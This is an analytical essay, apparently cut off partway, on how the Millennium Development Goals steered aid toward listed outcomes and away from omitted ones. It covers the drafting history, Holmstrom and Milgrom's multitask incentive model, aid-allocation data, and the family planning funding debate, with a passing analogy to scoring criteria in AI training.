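# How target lists shift effort away from what they omit: the global development goals and AI training

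## The Millennium Development Goals and why a list can misdirect effort

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) were eight aims for reducing poverty, hunger, disease and lack of schooling, most with a deadline of 2015. The United Nations published them in 2001. For the next fourteen years, governments, aid donors and international agencies used them to track progress and, increasingly, to decide what to fund. A longer list, the Sustainable Development Goals, then replaced them.

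The list has three levels. A goal is a broad aim, such as improving maternal health. A target is a commitment under that goal with a deadline, in this case to cut the maternal mortality ratio (mothers' deaths per 100,000 live births) by three quarters between 1990 and 2015. An indicator is a statistic that measures progress toward the target. The two indicators for maternal health were the mortality ratio and the share of births with a skilled health worker present.

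Admirers credit the MDGs with keeping poverty on the world's agenda. Critics complain that a short list pulls money and attention away from whatever it omits. A *listed outcome* is something people value that the list rewards or tracks, and an *omitted outcome* is something they value that it does not. The complaint is then that listed outcomes improved because omitted ones lost money and attention. Anyone who gives an agent a written list of objectives runs this risk, including developers who train AI systems against scored criteria.

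### From the conferences of the 1990s to the Road Map

Most of the list's content came from a series of large UN conferences on children (New York, 1990), education (Jomtien, Thailand, 1990), the environment (Rio de Janeiro, 1992), population (Cairo, 1994), social development (Copenhagen, 1995), women (Beijing, 1995) and food (Rome, 1996). *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) describes these conferences as unusually open, with campaign groups taking part alongside ministries. They produced broad agendas, many of which gave a central place to human rights and to reducing inequality.

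Donors turned the agendas into a list. Hulme (2007), in *The Making of the Millennium Development Goals*, traces the idea to a gloomy meeting in Paris in May 1995 of the Development Assistance Committee, the donors' group within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Aid had been falling since the end of the Cold War, and nobody had a clear idea what to do. Ministers liked a proposal for a review group but left without planning to set one up. In the car park, the American representative, Colin Bradford, stopped the Dutch minister, Jan Pronk, in his car and asked whether to push for the group anyway. Pronk agreed, and Bradford went back inside to persuade the chair. The group asked the committee's staff to pull the UN conference declarations together, and that exercise became its main product. In May 1996 the committee published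 seven International Development Goals.

The 1996 goals were shaped by the donors' civil services, which had adopted results-based management, the practice of setting measurable targets and checking performance against them. The document could include human rights and democracy as desirable "qualitative factors", but a goal had to be narrower and countable. Britain and Japan at first wanted a single goal, on income poverty. The compromise put income poverty first, followed by primary schooling, gender equality in schooling, child and maternal mortality, reproductive health and the environment. Hulme adds that the donors weakened a Copenhagen pledge to eradicate extreme poverty by 2015 into a pledge to halve it. Vandemoortele (2011), one of the architects of the MDGs, instead writes in *The MDG Story* that rich countries failed to get any poverty target agreed at Copenhagen, and so wrote their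 own. The 1996 list contained no specific commitments for rich countries and had little resonance in poor ones.

The UN was meanwhile preparing a statement for its own summit in September 2000. Secretary-General Kofi Annan's preparatory report, published in April, omitted reproductive health and, more surprisingly, child and maternal mortality. Two months later the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD jointly issued *A Better World for All*, which repeated the donors' goals almost exactly, including access to reproductive health services by 2015. The UN had therefore issued two different sets of priorities before the summit. The Millennium Declaration, which 189 countries approved on 8 September, restored child and maternal mortality but not reproductive health.

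Having two lists was awkward for everybody, and the issue came to a head at a World Bank meeting in March 2001. Mark Malloch Brown, head of the UN Development Programme, treated the donors' goals as a step towards the Declaration, which had now superseded them. Bradford replied that the donors' goals were few, concrete and possible to monitor, and later passed round a handwritten note matching the items on the two lists. A group of officials from the UN, the World Bank, the IMF and the OECD merged the lists. Vandemoortele, who co-chaired the group, says that it took its targets word for word from the Declaration, because UN staff had no authority to change text that governments had agreed. Hulme infers from the final list that the group started with the donors' list and added points from the Declaration afterwards. Both can be right, since Vandemoortele is describing the wording and Hulme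 the structure.

The officials also had to choose a starting year. Rich and poor countries had disagreed about how ambitious to be, so the Declaration called for poverty to halve by 2015 without saying from when. The group chose 1990 because most of the conference targets had used that year and the promised cuts looked unrealistic over fifteen years. As a result, eleven of the twenty-five years had already passed when the list came out.

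The Millennium Development Goals came out in September 2001 as a four-page annex to the Road Map, the United Nations Secretary-General's plan for carrying out the Millennium Declaration. The annex listed 8 goals, 18 targets and 48 indicators.

| Goal | Main commitments | Targets | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Poverty and hunger | Halve the share of people living on less than a dollar a day, and the share suffering from hunger, 1990–2015 | 2 | 5 |
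| 2. Primary education | A full course of primary schooling for every child by 2015 | 1 | 3 |
| 3. Gender equality | No gender gap in primary and secondary schooling, preferably by 2005, or at any level by 2015 | 1 | 4 |
| 4. Child mortality | Cut under-five mortality by two thirds, 1990–2015 | 1 | 3 |
| 5. Maternal health | Cut the maternal mortality ratio by three quarters, 1990–2015 | 1 | 2 |
| 6. HIV/AIDS, malaria and other diseases | Halt and begin to reverse their spread by 2015 | 2 | 7 |
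| 7. Environment | Reverse the loss of environmental resources; halve the share of people without safe water by 2015; improve the lives of 100 million slum dwellers by 2020 | 3 | 7 |
| 8. Global partnership | Trade, aid, debt relief, youth employment, medicines and technology, with no dates | 7 | 17 |

(Additions in 2007 took the totals to 21 targets and 60 indicators, by the count in the European Commission's *Progress made on the Millennium Development Goals and key challenges* (2010).)

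The annex says that goals and targets should be limited in number, stable over time and clear to a broad audience, and that clear, stable numbers can help to trigger action and new alliances. A decade later, Vandemoortele was still defending a short list against people who wanted an "MDG-plus" list that included their own concern. Vandemoortele argued that the list was meant for politicians, preachers, teachers and journalists, who would stop understanding it if it covered every aspect of development. Development professionals had their own tools and did not need a list. Vandemoortele advised people whose concerns were left out to argue for them through the existing goals. Someone who cares about infrastructure, for example, can use the MDGs to ask for it, because anyone can see that reaching them takes roads and bridges. This is decent advice for people whose omitted concern helps to produce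 a listed outcome, but it is not much use to the others.

### What the drafters left out, and why

According to the annex, the list "does not undercut in any way" the other agreements of the 1990s conferences. But the list is very short compared with those agreements, and its omissions have different causes.

According to Vandemoortele, the group kept only targets with agreed indicators and robust statistics, "but not without making some exceptions". This rule excluded governance and human rights, as well as the quality of education and the affordability of water. The annex does mention good governance under a target about trade and finance, but it has no indicator for it.

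Measurability alone did not determine what went on the list. Maternal mortality stayed on it, though researchers in Fukuda-Parr and colleagues' project describe it as notoriously difficult to measure. Goal 8, which covered the rich countries' obligations, had no dates and few numbers, clearly breaching the results-based principles that donors had pressed on everyone else. Hulme attributes this to the power of the stronger OECD members, which would agree to a general direction but not to amounts or deadlines.

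Reproductive health is the clearest case of an omission that politics caused. At Cairo in 1994, governments had promised universal access to reproductive health care by 2015. The Holy See and a few conservative Muslim governments opposed the goal, in what *Reproductive Health and the Millennium Development Goals* calls an "unholy alliance". Hulme names Sudan, Libya and Iran, and gives two reasons so few states prevailed. The G77, the bloc of about 130 developing countries, was split and settled on a position that would not offend its most conservative members, and Annan would not risk the bloc's support for the Declaration. Hulme writes that the goal "disappeared" during the 2001 negotiations, but Vandemoortele disputes this timing because the Declaration had never mentioned it. The goal was on the donors' list, and officials left it out when they merged that list with the Declaration in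 2001.

The International Women's Health Coalition, an advocacy group, warned of this before the Road Map appeared. In an alert titled *UN: Reproductive Health Goal Dropped*, the coalition listed the excuses it had heard. One was that nobody could measure the goal. The coalition answered that governments had already agreed on a measure at a five-year review of the Cairo conference: 60 per cent of primary health and family planning facilities should offer a defined range of services by 2005, 80 per cent by 2010 and all of them by 2015. Another excuse was that indicators on contraception, maternal deaths and HIV could stand in for the whole. The coalition replied that the point of Cairo had been to offer these services together. The alert is a campaigner's account, but its point about measurement is hard to dispute. The Road Map did include contraceptive prevalence, as indicator 19, but used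 it to track the spread of HIV.

Secondary schooling was dropped earlier and more quietly. The Jomtien agenda of 1990 had included it, along with early childhood education, adult literacy and the quality of teaching. By 1996 the donors were asking for universal schooling only at primary level, and they mentioned secondary school only in the call to close the gap between girls and boys. The Road Map kept that pattern, so a country where one girl in ten and one boy in ten went to secondary school would have met the target for closing the gap. The reason for the omission may be the general slant towards a minimum of basic needs that Hulme sees in the list. It cannot be missing data, because calculating the ratio of girls to boys in secondary school already requires enrolment counts.

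The opening chapter of the Millennium Declaration includes equality among its values, but the goals gave inequality no target and only one indicator, the poorest fifth's share of national consumption. The annex recommends breaking the figures down by region, sex and social group "where relevant", but the targets are totals and averages, and a government can improve an average without reaching its poorest people. Fukuda-Parr, in a short article for the policy centre ECDPM, *MDG Strengths as Weaknesses* (2013), blames this on the search for consensus, which favours the least that everybody will accept. Vandemoortele defends a short list but thinks that growing gaps within countries were the main reason the world was off track.

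### From a reporting tool to a plan

The drafters introduced the list as a way to "harmonize reporting" among agencies that had been tracking different things. In response, the United Nations General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a progress report every year and a comprehensive one every five years, drawing on the Road Map.

By 2005 the UN was using the goals as targets for national planning, a change that Fukuda-Parr and colleagues trace through two documents from that year. In his report *In Larger Freedom*, Annan discussed the goals in this way and wanted countries that already had poverty reduction strategies to alter them to reach the MDGs on time. *Investing in Development*, from the UN's Millennium Project, set out how to achieve the goals and recommended national strategies aimed at the quantitative targets. In 2010 a UN declaration suggested actions for each goal.

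The MDGs were partly intended to shape priorities from the start. According to the 2001 annex, the list was kept short to "help focus national and international priority-setting", and Vandemoortele describes the ultimate aim as bringing national priorities into line with the goals. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the MDGs were never meant to set an agenda. The shift from drawing attention to a few outcomes to building budgets and national programmes around their exact numbers came later.

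Omissions do more harm when the goals are used for planning rather than reporting. Leaving secondary schooling out of a progress report makes the report less informative, but leaving it out of a spending plan means that somebody does not get a school. Planning also exposed a flaw that mattered less in reporting. The targets extrapolated worldwide trends, and Vandemoortele argues that nobody should have applied them country by country. Some countries, many of them African, started so far behind that they could not plausibly meet the targets by 2015. Others already had universal or nearly universal primary schooling when the list came out, and Fukuda-Parr points out that they needed more secondary and tertiary places and better teaching.

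### An agent with several tasks

Economists had a theory of this problem ten years before the Road Map. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, try to explain why most employees get a fixed wage, when standard theory predicted that employers would reward performance wherever they could measure it. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, and that rewarding one steers effort away from the rest. Their leading example is paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover.

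In the model an agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, t₁, t₂ and so on, at a personal cost C(t). The effort produces a benefit B(t) for the principal, the person or body the agent works for. The principal cannot see effort directly, only noisy signals of it, and pays a fixed sum plus a commission α on each signal. The agent then raises effort on each task until the cost of a little more equals the commission for it. Knowing this, the principal looks for the commissions that maximise the joint gain

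B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα.

The last term is a deduction for risk. Noisy signals make the agent's income uncertain, r measures how much the agent dislikes this uncertainty, and Σ describes the noise.

Now let task 1 be the basic skills that tests capture and task 2 the higher-order thinking that nothing captures. Provided that teachers put some effort into both, the best commission on test scores is

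α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are how much the principal gains from a little more effort on each task, and σ₁² is the noise in the test. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly extra work on each task gets harder as the agent does more of it. The important term is C₁₂, which is how much harder extra work on one task makes extra work on the other. The tasks are substitutes if C₁₂ is positive, because they compete for the same hours, and complements if it is negative, because doing one makes the other easier.

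Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so the denominator is 1, and set B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ to 1. If the tasks do not interact (C₁₂ = 0), the best commission is 1, the full value of the work. The best commission falls to 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5 and rises to 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5. The test is the same in all three cases, so the right strength of reward for a measured task depends on how that reward affects the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the formula can give a negative commission for useful work.

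The most striking result in the paper concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice, and the job is worthless if those get no attention at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder is content to work a certain number of hours without any bonus and does not mind which task those hours go to. On a fixed wage, the builder will therefore divide the hours as the owner asks. If the owner adds any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder will spend every hour on finishing on time, and the job will be worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus. This holds even if the builder does not mind risk, so it does not depend on the usual argument for weak incentives, which is that strong ones expose the worker to risk.

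That all-or-nothing switch comes from the assumptions, and a dollar presumably would not make real builders stop being polite. Some evidence supports the milder version. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent agents. They also cite fast-food chains, where franchise holders keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned branches typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit.

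The paper also describes remedies other than paying less for the measured task. A principal can forbid activities that compete for the agent's time. The principal can also split the work, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong rewards and another the hard-to-measure tasks with weak rewards. For a government, the nearest equivalent to this split would be a separate agency, with its own protected budget, for whatever the list omits.

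The rewards for raising school enrolment were looser than a commission. Ministries could gain aid, praise, or a place among the countries "on track". But the assumption that tasks compete is, if anything, safer for a budget than for a builder's day, because a tired builder can work another hour, while a ministry can't spend the same money on two services. The shift of limited resources from an unrewarded task to a rewarded one is called the *substitution effect*.

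### A budget of 100

In a simple model, a ministry divides a budget of 100 between two services, spending p on a listed one and h on an omitted one. The true value to the public is √p + √h. The square roots mean that each extra unit of money does less good as a service's budget grows, so underfunding either one is wasteful. A ministry that weights the two equally spends 50 on each, for a value of 14.14.

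Once the list is introduced, the ministry counts the listed service double. It now maximises 2√p + √h, so it spends 80 on p and 20 on h. True value falls to 13.42, about 5 per cent below where it started, while spending on the omitted service falls by 60 per cent. Someone watching only the total might miss that cut.

Lists also raise money, which was a large part of the MDGs' purpose. The following figures are for a growing budget that the ministry still splits four to one.

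| Budget | Listed service (p) | Omitted service (h) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, equal weights | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 100, double weight on p | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 111 | 89 | 22 | 14.14 |
| 150 | 120 | 30 | 16.43 |
| 250 | 200 | 50 | 21.21 |
| 300 | 240 | 60 | 23.24 |

Total value returns to its old level when the budget reaches about 111, but the omitted service does not return to 50 until the budget reaches 250. Between those two budgets, the list does good overall but harms the service it omits, so its defenders and critics can both be right about the same country in the same year.

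*Absolute crowding out* means that an omitted outcome gets less money or effort, or does worse, than it would have without the list. If the list brought in all the new money, this happens at every budget under 250 in the table. *Relative neglect* means that an omitted outcome gains less than the listed ones and so loses share, though it may still improve. This happens at a budget of 300, where h has risen by a fifth while p has nearly quintupled.

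It is hard to tell the two apart because nobody can observe what would have happened without the list. Suppose the budget would have grown to 300 even without it, and an even split would have given the omitted service 150. With the list, the service gets 60, which is more than it had before but much less than 150. Spending on a service can therefore rise even when the list has crowded it out in absolute terms. Any judgment of the list depends heavily on whether it attracted new money or only redirected money that was coming anyway.

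The example also assumes that the ministry had the balance right before the list was introduced. Defenders of global goals say that the purpose is to draw attention to neglected things, so suppose instead that the ministry had been giving the listed service half the weight it deserved, and was spending 20 on it and 80 on the other. Doubling the weight corrects the mistake. The split becomes 50 and 50, and true value rises from 13.42 to 14.14 without any new money. The public is better off even though the omitted service still loses 30, which is absolute crowding out.

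Work on a listed goal can shrink to the part of the goal that the indicator measures, a separate distortion called *narrowing*.

The harm to omitted outcomes should reverse when the listed and omitted outcomes are complements, meaning that progress on one makes the other easier to provide. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this corresponds to a negative C₁₂. A reward for the measured task then also increases effort on the unmeasured one, so the best commission rises. For example, a clinic that a government builds to vaccinate infants can also treat their mothers, and children who finish primary school are the next candidates for secondary school. It isn't enough for the two outcomes to be worth more together. The builder's punctuality and courtesy were worth more together, which is why the bonus did so much damage.

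A list can help the service it omits if spending on the listed service benefits both, but with a fixed budget that benefit must be large. Suppose each unit spent on the listed service also delivers s units of the omitted one, and the ministry ignores this and splits its money as before. With a budget of 100, the omitted service gains from the list only if s is greater than 1, which would mean that spending on vaccination helps mothers more than spending on maternal care does. If the list has raised the budget to 150, the omitted service gains whenever s is above about 0.29.

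## Where aid money and policy attention went, 2001–2007

In the years after the list came out, rich countries gave more aid and shifted it towards schools, clinics and HIV programmes and away from roads, power and farming. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues compiled the figures below from OECD records of what member governments committed to each sector. The percentages are shares of sector-allocable aid, which is aid that a donor assigns to a particular sector, so they exclude debt relief, emergency relief and general budget support. The dollar amounts are yearly averages at 2011 prices.

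| Sector | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social services | 43% ($15.8bn) | 57% ($30.7bn) | 55% ($46.2bn) |
| – Education | 10% ($3.6bn) | 14% ($7.4bn) | 12% ($9.6bn) |
| – Health, not counting HIV | 6% ($2.3bn) | 8% ($4.1bn) | 6% ($5.3bn) |
| – HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 1% ($0.4bn) | 4% ($2.1bn) | 7% ($5.7bn) |
| – Water and sanitation | 10% ($3.6bn) | 7% ($3.8bn) | 7% ($5.9bn) |
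| Economic infrastructure | 32% ($11.8bn) | 21% ($11.5bn) | 22% ($18.2bn) |
| Production | 13% ($4.9bn) | 10% ($5.6bn) | 10% ($8.2bn) |
| – Agriculture | 7% ($2.8bn) | 5% ($2.8bn) | 5% ($4.6bn) |
| – Food crops (part of agriculture) | under 1% ($161m) | under 1% ($101m) | under 1% ($245m) |
| Cross-cutting | 12% ($4.5bn) | 12% ($6.3bn) | 13% ($10.7bn) |

Social services expanded after 2000 mainly through new aid, with little money taken from infrastructure. Total aid to these sectors rose by 46 per cent, from $37.2 billion a year to $54.1 billion, and social services received almost nine-tenths of the increase. Infrastructure's share fell by a third, but the amount it received fell by only 3 per cent. By 2007–2011 it was receiving about 50 per cent more than in the late 1990s, though its share had barely recovered.

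Food crops are the only other row where the dollar amount fell. It fell by 37 per cent, but the base was so small that a few large projects could account for the drop. Agriculture as a whole received 2 per cent more while the total grew by 46 per cent, a clear case of relative neglect.

Whether infrastructure suffered absolute crowding out depends on what donors would have done without the list. If the list attracted all of the new money, infrastructure aid would have stayed at $11.8 billion a year without the list, so the list reduced it by about $0.3 billion a year. If the money was coming anyway and infrastructure would have kept its 32 per cent share, it would have received about $17.2 billion a year, so the list reduced infrastructure aid by $5.7 billion a year. The actual loss is probably somewhere in between, but the aid figures alone aren't enough to narrow the range.

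Being on the list did not guarantee money either. Safe water had its own target, yet the share of aid going to water and sanitation fell from 10 to 7 per cent. Hunger was half of Goal 1, yet aid for food production shrank. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues call hunger, employment and the global partnership the "poor cousins" of the list, and attribute the later revival of interest in food to the 2008 price crisis.

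### How much of the shift came before 2001

Aid was already shifting towards social services when the list appeared. In *Do Donors Target Aid in Line with the Millennium Development Goals?* (2007), Thiele, Nunnenkamp and Dreher put social services at 20.7 per cent of all aid in 1990–1992 and 34.5 per cent in 2002–2004. As a share of the four main groups in the table above, social services rose from 30 to 54 per cent. They had already reached 43 per cent in 1995–2000, so around half of the shift came before the list. This estimate is rough because Thiele and colleagues include multilateral donors and Fukuda-Parr and colleagues do not.

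In the same comparison, the shares going to production sectors and infrastructure fell at different times. The production share fell from about 25 per cent in the early 1990s to 13 per cent in the late 1990s, and then only three points further, to 10 per cent. The infrastructure share held at 30 to 32 per cent through the 1990s and dropped to 21 per cent after 2001. If the list displaced either, it was more likely infrastructure, because most of the decline in production came before 2001.

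Target-setting in general may still have had an effect. The UN conferences began in 1990 and donors had their own list of goals from 1996, so written goals may explain part of the earlier shift too.

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, warned in its *Trade and Development Report, 2008* that donors might design aid too narrowly around the indicators, and that aid for productive capacity, jobs and structural change "risks being neglected". But it attributed much of the change in the aid budget to debt write-offs and aid to Iraq and Afghanistan. These reduced the combined share of aid going to infrastructure, social services and production from 59 per cent in the late 1990s to 51 per cent in 2002–2006. Debt relief rose from $3.4 billion a year in 2000–2002 to $17.5 billion a year in 2004–2006.

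Debt relief was itself on the list, under Goal 8. UNCTAD estimates that each extra dollar of it reduced a donor's other aid by 22 to 28 cents, so it took money from several other listed items as well as from things the list omitted. Debt relief cannot explain the move from infrastructure to social services in the table, though, because those percentages exclude it.

### Did anyone plan by the goals?

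If the list caused the shift, its influence should be visible in what governments and donors planned to do. For *Are the MDGs Priority in Development Strategies and Aid Programmes?* (2008), Fukuda-Parr read the poverty reduction strategies of 22 countries, 14 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Poor countries had used these documents to negotiate aid since 1999. Fukuda-Parr checked whether each strategy only mentioned a priority, made it a core objective, gave it an action plan or set a numerical target for it.

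Nearly all the strategies endorsed the goals, and 13 of the 22 used them as planning targets to some extent. More than 15 countries had action plans for income poverty, primary schooling, HIV, and water and sanitation, but six or fewer had plans for decent work, women's political representation or access to medicines, which the goals also covered. Maternal health is the oddest case, because more than 15 strategies set a target for it but six or fewer had an action plan.

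Some outcomes without a target on the list still received attention. More than 15 strategies had action plans for the rule of law and against corruption. Donors had another way to promote these, since, as UNCTAD notes, they often made aid conditional on good governance. Minority rights and a free press, which are also part of governance, received much less attention.

The planning was also fairly shallow. With help from the UN's Millennium Project, many of these governments had estimated what reaching the goals would cost, but none of the 22 strategies mentioned the estimates. Only Cambodia and Malawi adapted the global targets to local conditions, and their changes were minor.

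Fukuda-Parr also read the policy statements of 21 donor programmes and found even less evidence that donors used the list to plan. Nineteen named the environment as a core priority and 17 named human rights, which the list left out. Fifteen named education, 15 peace and security, and 13 income poverty. Few stressed maternal or child mortality. Fukuda-Parr concludes that donors used the goals to describe the purpose of development, but finds little evidence that they used them to allocate money. Donors can name a priority without funding it, however, and the review did not compare these statements with any from before 2001.

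Thiele and colleagues used aid commitments for 2002–2004 to test whether the countries worst off on each goal got more of the matching kind of aid. Countries with low school enrolment, for example, should have received more aid for basic education. The sample covered up to 140 recipients. They measured need in about 2000, so that the aid could not have caused it, and allowed for each country's income and how democratic it was. Because most donors give nothing to many countries, they used a Tobit model, a form of regression suited to data with many zeros. They ran it with every country counted equally, with countries weighted by population, and with population weights but without China and India.

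Only hunger and HIV predicted the matching aid in all three versions of the model. Child mortality, maternal mortality and tuberculosis predicted aid for basic health when the model weighted countries by population. Aid matched need least closely in education. None of the eleven donors that Thiele and colleagues examined separately gave more basic-education aid to countries where fewer children enrolled in or completed primary school. France spent 19 per cent of its aid on education but about 1 per cent on basic education.

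Education aid doubled after 2000, but most of it did not go to primary schooling, the subject of Goal 2. Donors raised basic education's share of all aid from 0.8 per cent in 1990–1992 to 2.8 per cent in 2002–2004, but they did not direct it to the countries furthest from the target. The hunger result is also weaker evidence that the goals influenced donors than it looks, since it rests mainly on emergency food aid, which donors would presumably have sent to hungry countries anyway. HIV was the only goal that donors clearly followed, and it also had the support of a powerful movement.

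Hailu and Tsukada (2012), in *Is the Distribution of Foreign Aid MDG-Sensitive?*, reach the more positive conclusion that aid moved towards the countries furthest behind. They scored 108 developing countries on their standing across all the goals in 2001 and compared the scores with the aid each country received afterwards. Unlike Thiele and colleagues' study, theirs follows aid over several years, but it covers which countries got aid, not what the aid was for. Afghanistan is one of their eight lowest-scoring countries, and donors had reasons to send money there after 2001 that had little to do with the goals. UNCTAD found no significant correlation between a country's income per head and its aid per head in 2004–2006.

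### Family planning

Critics of the list often cite family planning. The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) tracks population assistance, its term for donor spending on the programme that governments agreed at Cairo in 1994. UNFPA's *Financial Resource Flows for Population Activities in 2007* reports that family planning's share of this spending fell from 55 per cent in 1995 to 5 per cent in 2007, while the share for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases rose from 9 per cent to 75 per cent.

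The amounts are in millions of dollars, without adjustment for inflation.

| Year | Family planning | Reproductive health | HIV and other STDs | Research and data | Family planning's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 723 | 237 | 118 | 237 | 55% |
| 1997 | 653 | 441 | 294 | 245 | 40% |
| 2000 | 518 | 516 | 575 | 163 | 29% |
| 2002 | 725 | 782 | 1,339 | 316 | 23% |
| 2003 | 405 | 1,091 | 1,862 | 489 | 11% |
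| 2007 | 438 | 1,490 | 6,575 | 263 | 5% |

Family planning assistance fell from $723 million in 1995, out of about $1.3 billion across the four categories, to either $438 million or $462 million in 2007. UNFPA gives both figures for 2007, so the fall was between 36 and 39 per cent. UNFPA also publishes a series in which population assistance grows from $2.03 billion in 1995 to $8.73 billion in 2007, but that series includes loans from development banks, which the percentages for each category exclude. Applying the percentages to those totals would wrongly give a fall from $1.1 billion to $440 million, or about 60 per cent. Adjusting for inflation makes the decline steeper. In 1993 prices, using UNFPA's conversion, which starts in 1997, family planning assistance fell from about $590 million that year to about $305 million in 2007.

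Almost all of the fall in family planning's share comes from the growth of HIV funding. If donors had kept family planning at $723 million, it would still have been only 8 per cent of the total in 2007. Changes in accounting also enlarged the HIV figure. UNFPA counted only HIV prevention until 1999, when it began to include treatment, and in 2005 it added spending by PEPFAR, the American government's emergency AIDS programme. But family planning was already down to 9 per cent in 2004, before PEPFAR was included.

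A more serious objection is that the family planning figure may be wrong. Petroni's 2009 letter, *The Decline in Funding for Family Planning*, criticised an article by John Bongaarts and Steven Sinding which said that funding had fallen by 30 per cent since the mid-1990s. Petroni had filled in the UNFPA survey for both the American government and a private foundation, and knew how hard it was to fit spending into its four categories, which came from the Cairo conference (ICPD). A researcher who helped to compile the data told Petroni that "the ICPD categories don't work". The conference had told donors to stop running family planning as a separate programme and to combine it with other care for women. Many did, and then had no separate figure to report. Britain, Sweden and Norway each reported spending nothing on family planning in 2005, although all three were funding it through broader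 health programmes. Some large foundations reported nothing at all.

The table gives Petroni some support. Between 2002 and 2003, aid for family planning fell by $320 million and aid for reproductive health rose by $309 million. This looks a lot like relabelling, though donors may have closed one kind of programme and opened another on that scale within a year.

In their reply, Bongaarts and Sinding agreed that it made sense to combine the two categories but denied that the decline was an illusion. If half of all reproductive health money went to family planning, as they assumed, family planning funding fell from 64 to 13 per cent of the total, and from $842 million to $718 million in constant dollars. They added that people running programmes had seen contraceptives and advice become harder to get.

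Family planning's share fell under any reasonable way of dividing the money, but its dollar amount may not have. Bongaarts and Sinding do not say how they adjusted for inflation. Their $842 million is the unadjusted 1995 figure: $723 million plus half of $237 million. The same sum for 2007 is about $1.18 billion, and reducing it to $718 million requires a much larger inflation adjustment than UNFPA's. If half of reproductive health money went to family planning, UNFPA's conversion gives a small rise, from $786 million in 1997 to $824 million in 2007. With that conversion, spending fell over those years only if the proportion was below about 44 per cent, and nobody knows what it was.

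The popular claim that donors cut family planning funding by a third or more is therefore not well established. Donors may instead have given it a very small share of a very large increase in funding. Services for women who wanted contraception could still have got worse, because the number of people needing it was growing. Developing countries and their citizens also spent their own money on population programmes, which UNFPA estimates at $18.5 billion in 2007, about twice what donors gave, although the poorest countries relied on donors far more.

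### Why the money moved to HIV

Most of the fall in family planning's share of funding came before the 2001 list. The share had dropped from 55 to 29 per cent by 2000, while HIV funding had grown almost fivefold. The donors' own 1996 list included reproductive health, but this did not stop the fall. Leaving reproductive health off the 2001 list can at most have prolonged the decline.

The HIV movement explains the growth in HIV funding better than the goals do. Nicoli Nattrass, who studied the HIV target for Fukuda-Parr and colleagues, argues that the movement did more to shape the goals than the goals did to create the movement. Activists were already organising in many countries, and funding was rising, when Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, made sure that HIV got onto the list. He then used the list to raise more money. The list may still have mattered, since Piot evidently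 valued a place on it. But HIV was listed partly because it already had strong support, so comparing its growth with that of omitted causes will exaggerate the list's effect.

Much of the new money also came from institutions built for the purpose. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria opened in 2002 and PEPFAR in 2003. The United States provided 41 per cent of donor countries' population assistance in 2007, so US decisions alone could change the worldwide shares.

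American politics may have hurt family planning more directly. Under the Mexico City policy, which dates from 1984, foreign organisations lose American family planning money if they provide or promote abortion, even with their own funds. President George W. Bush restored the policy in January 2001, a few months before the list came out, so their effects are hard to separate. But the policy restricts who may receive the money and does not set the amount. It also cannot explain the fall between 1995 and 2000, when it was not in force.

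Two other causes go back to the 1990s and would have weakened family planning whatever the UN put on its list. Many women's groups at Cairo distrusted family planning programmes, which they associated with rich countries trying to control the number of births in poor ones. Birth rates had also fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to about three, so some donors thought the problem was nearly solved.

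Judging by the totals, HIV money did not cause a general fall in other health aid. Aid for health other than HIV rose by 78 per cent after 2000, according to Fukuda-Parr and colleagues' table. Population assistance other than HIV grew by about 27 per cent after inflation between 1997 and 2007, according to UNFPA's figures.

Thiele and colleagues' results offer another check. If donors had paid for HIV programmes by cutting other health aid to the same countries, countries with more HIV should have received less of that aid than similar countries with less HIV. There was no such relationship when every country counted equally, and countries with more HIV got slightly more general health aid when the model weighted countries by population. This test would miss cuts made across all countries, such as when an official at a donor's head office might trim every country's health budget to pay for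 a new HIV fund. It also doesn't measure whether HIV programmes drew nurses and clinics away from other work, which can happen even when funding for both HIV and vaccination rises, because a clinic may still have only one nurse to do both jobs.

Family planning is still the strongest case for saying that HIV crowded something out, though it should have been one of the easiest omitted causes to defend. Its advocates presented it as a means to the listed goals, as Vandemoortele recommends. They had a good argument, because women who can avoid unwanted pregnancies are less likely to die in childbirth and their children are more likely to survive. UNFPA warned that the shift in funding could undermine efforts to reduce both maternal and infant deaths, each of which had its own goal. Family planning's share of the money still kept falling until 2006, and was still 5 per cent in 2007, the year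 the UN added reproductive health to the list.

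## The four targets added in 2007 and what followed

In 2007 the United Nations put reproductive health back on the list of Millennium Development Goal targets and added employment, drug treatment for HIV and biodiversity. This was the largest revision of the goals, and it is the closest thing to a test of whether adding an omitted outcome to the list can repair its neglect.

### From a summit sentence to a target

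UN officials could only use text that governments had agreed, so anyone who wanted a new target first had to get world leaders to adopt a new sentence. They had a chance to do this at the World Summit in New York in September 2005, which about 150 leaders attended.

Supporters of reproductive health had prepared for the target added in 2007. Thoraya Obaid, the head of UNFPA, called the earlier omission serious and complained that it had marginalised the issue just when it should have been a priority, according to a meeting record from ODI, a London think tank. The advocacy group PAI (2005) reported that a task force of the UN's Millennium Project had drafted a target of universal access to reproductive and sexual health services, through primary health care, by 2015.

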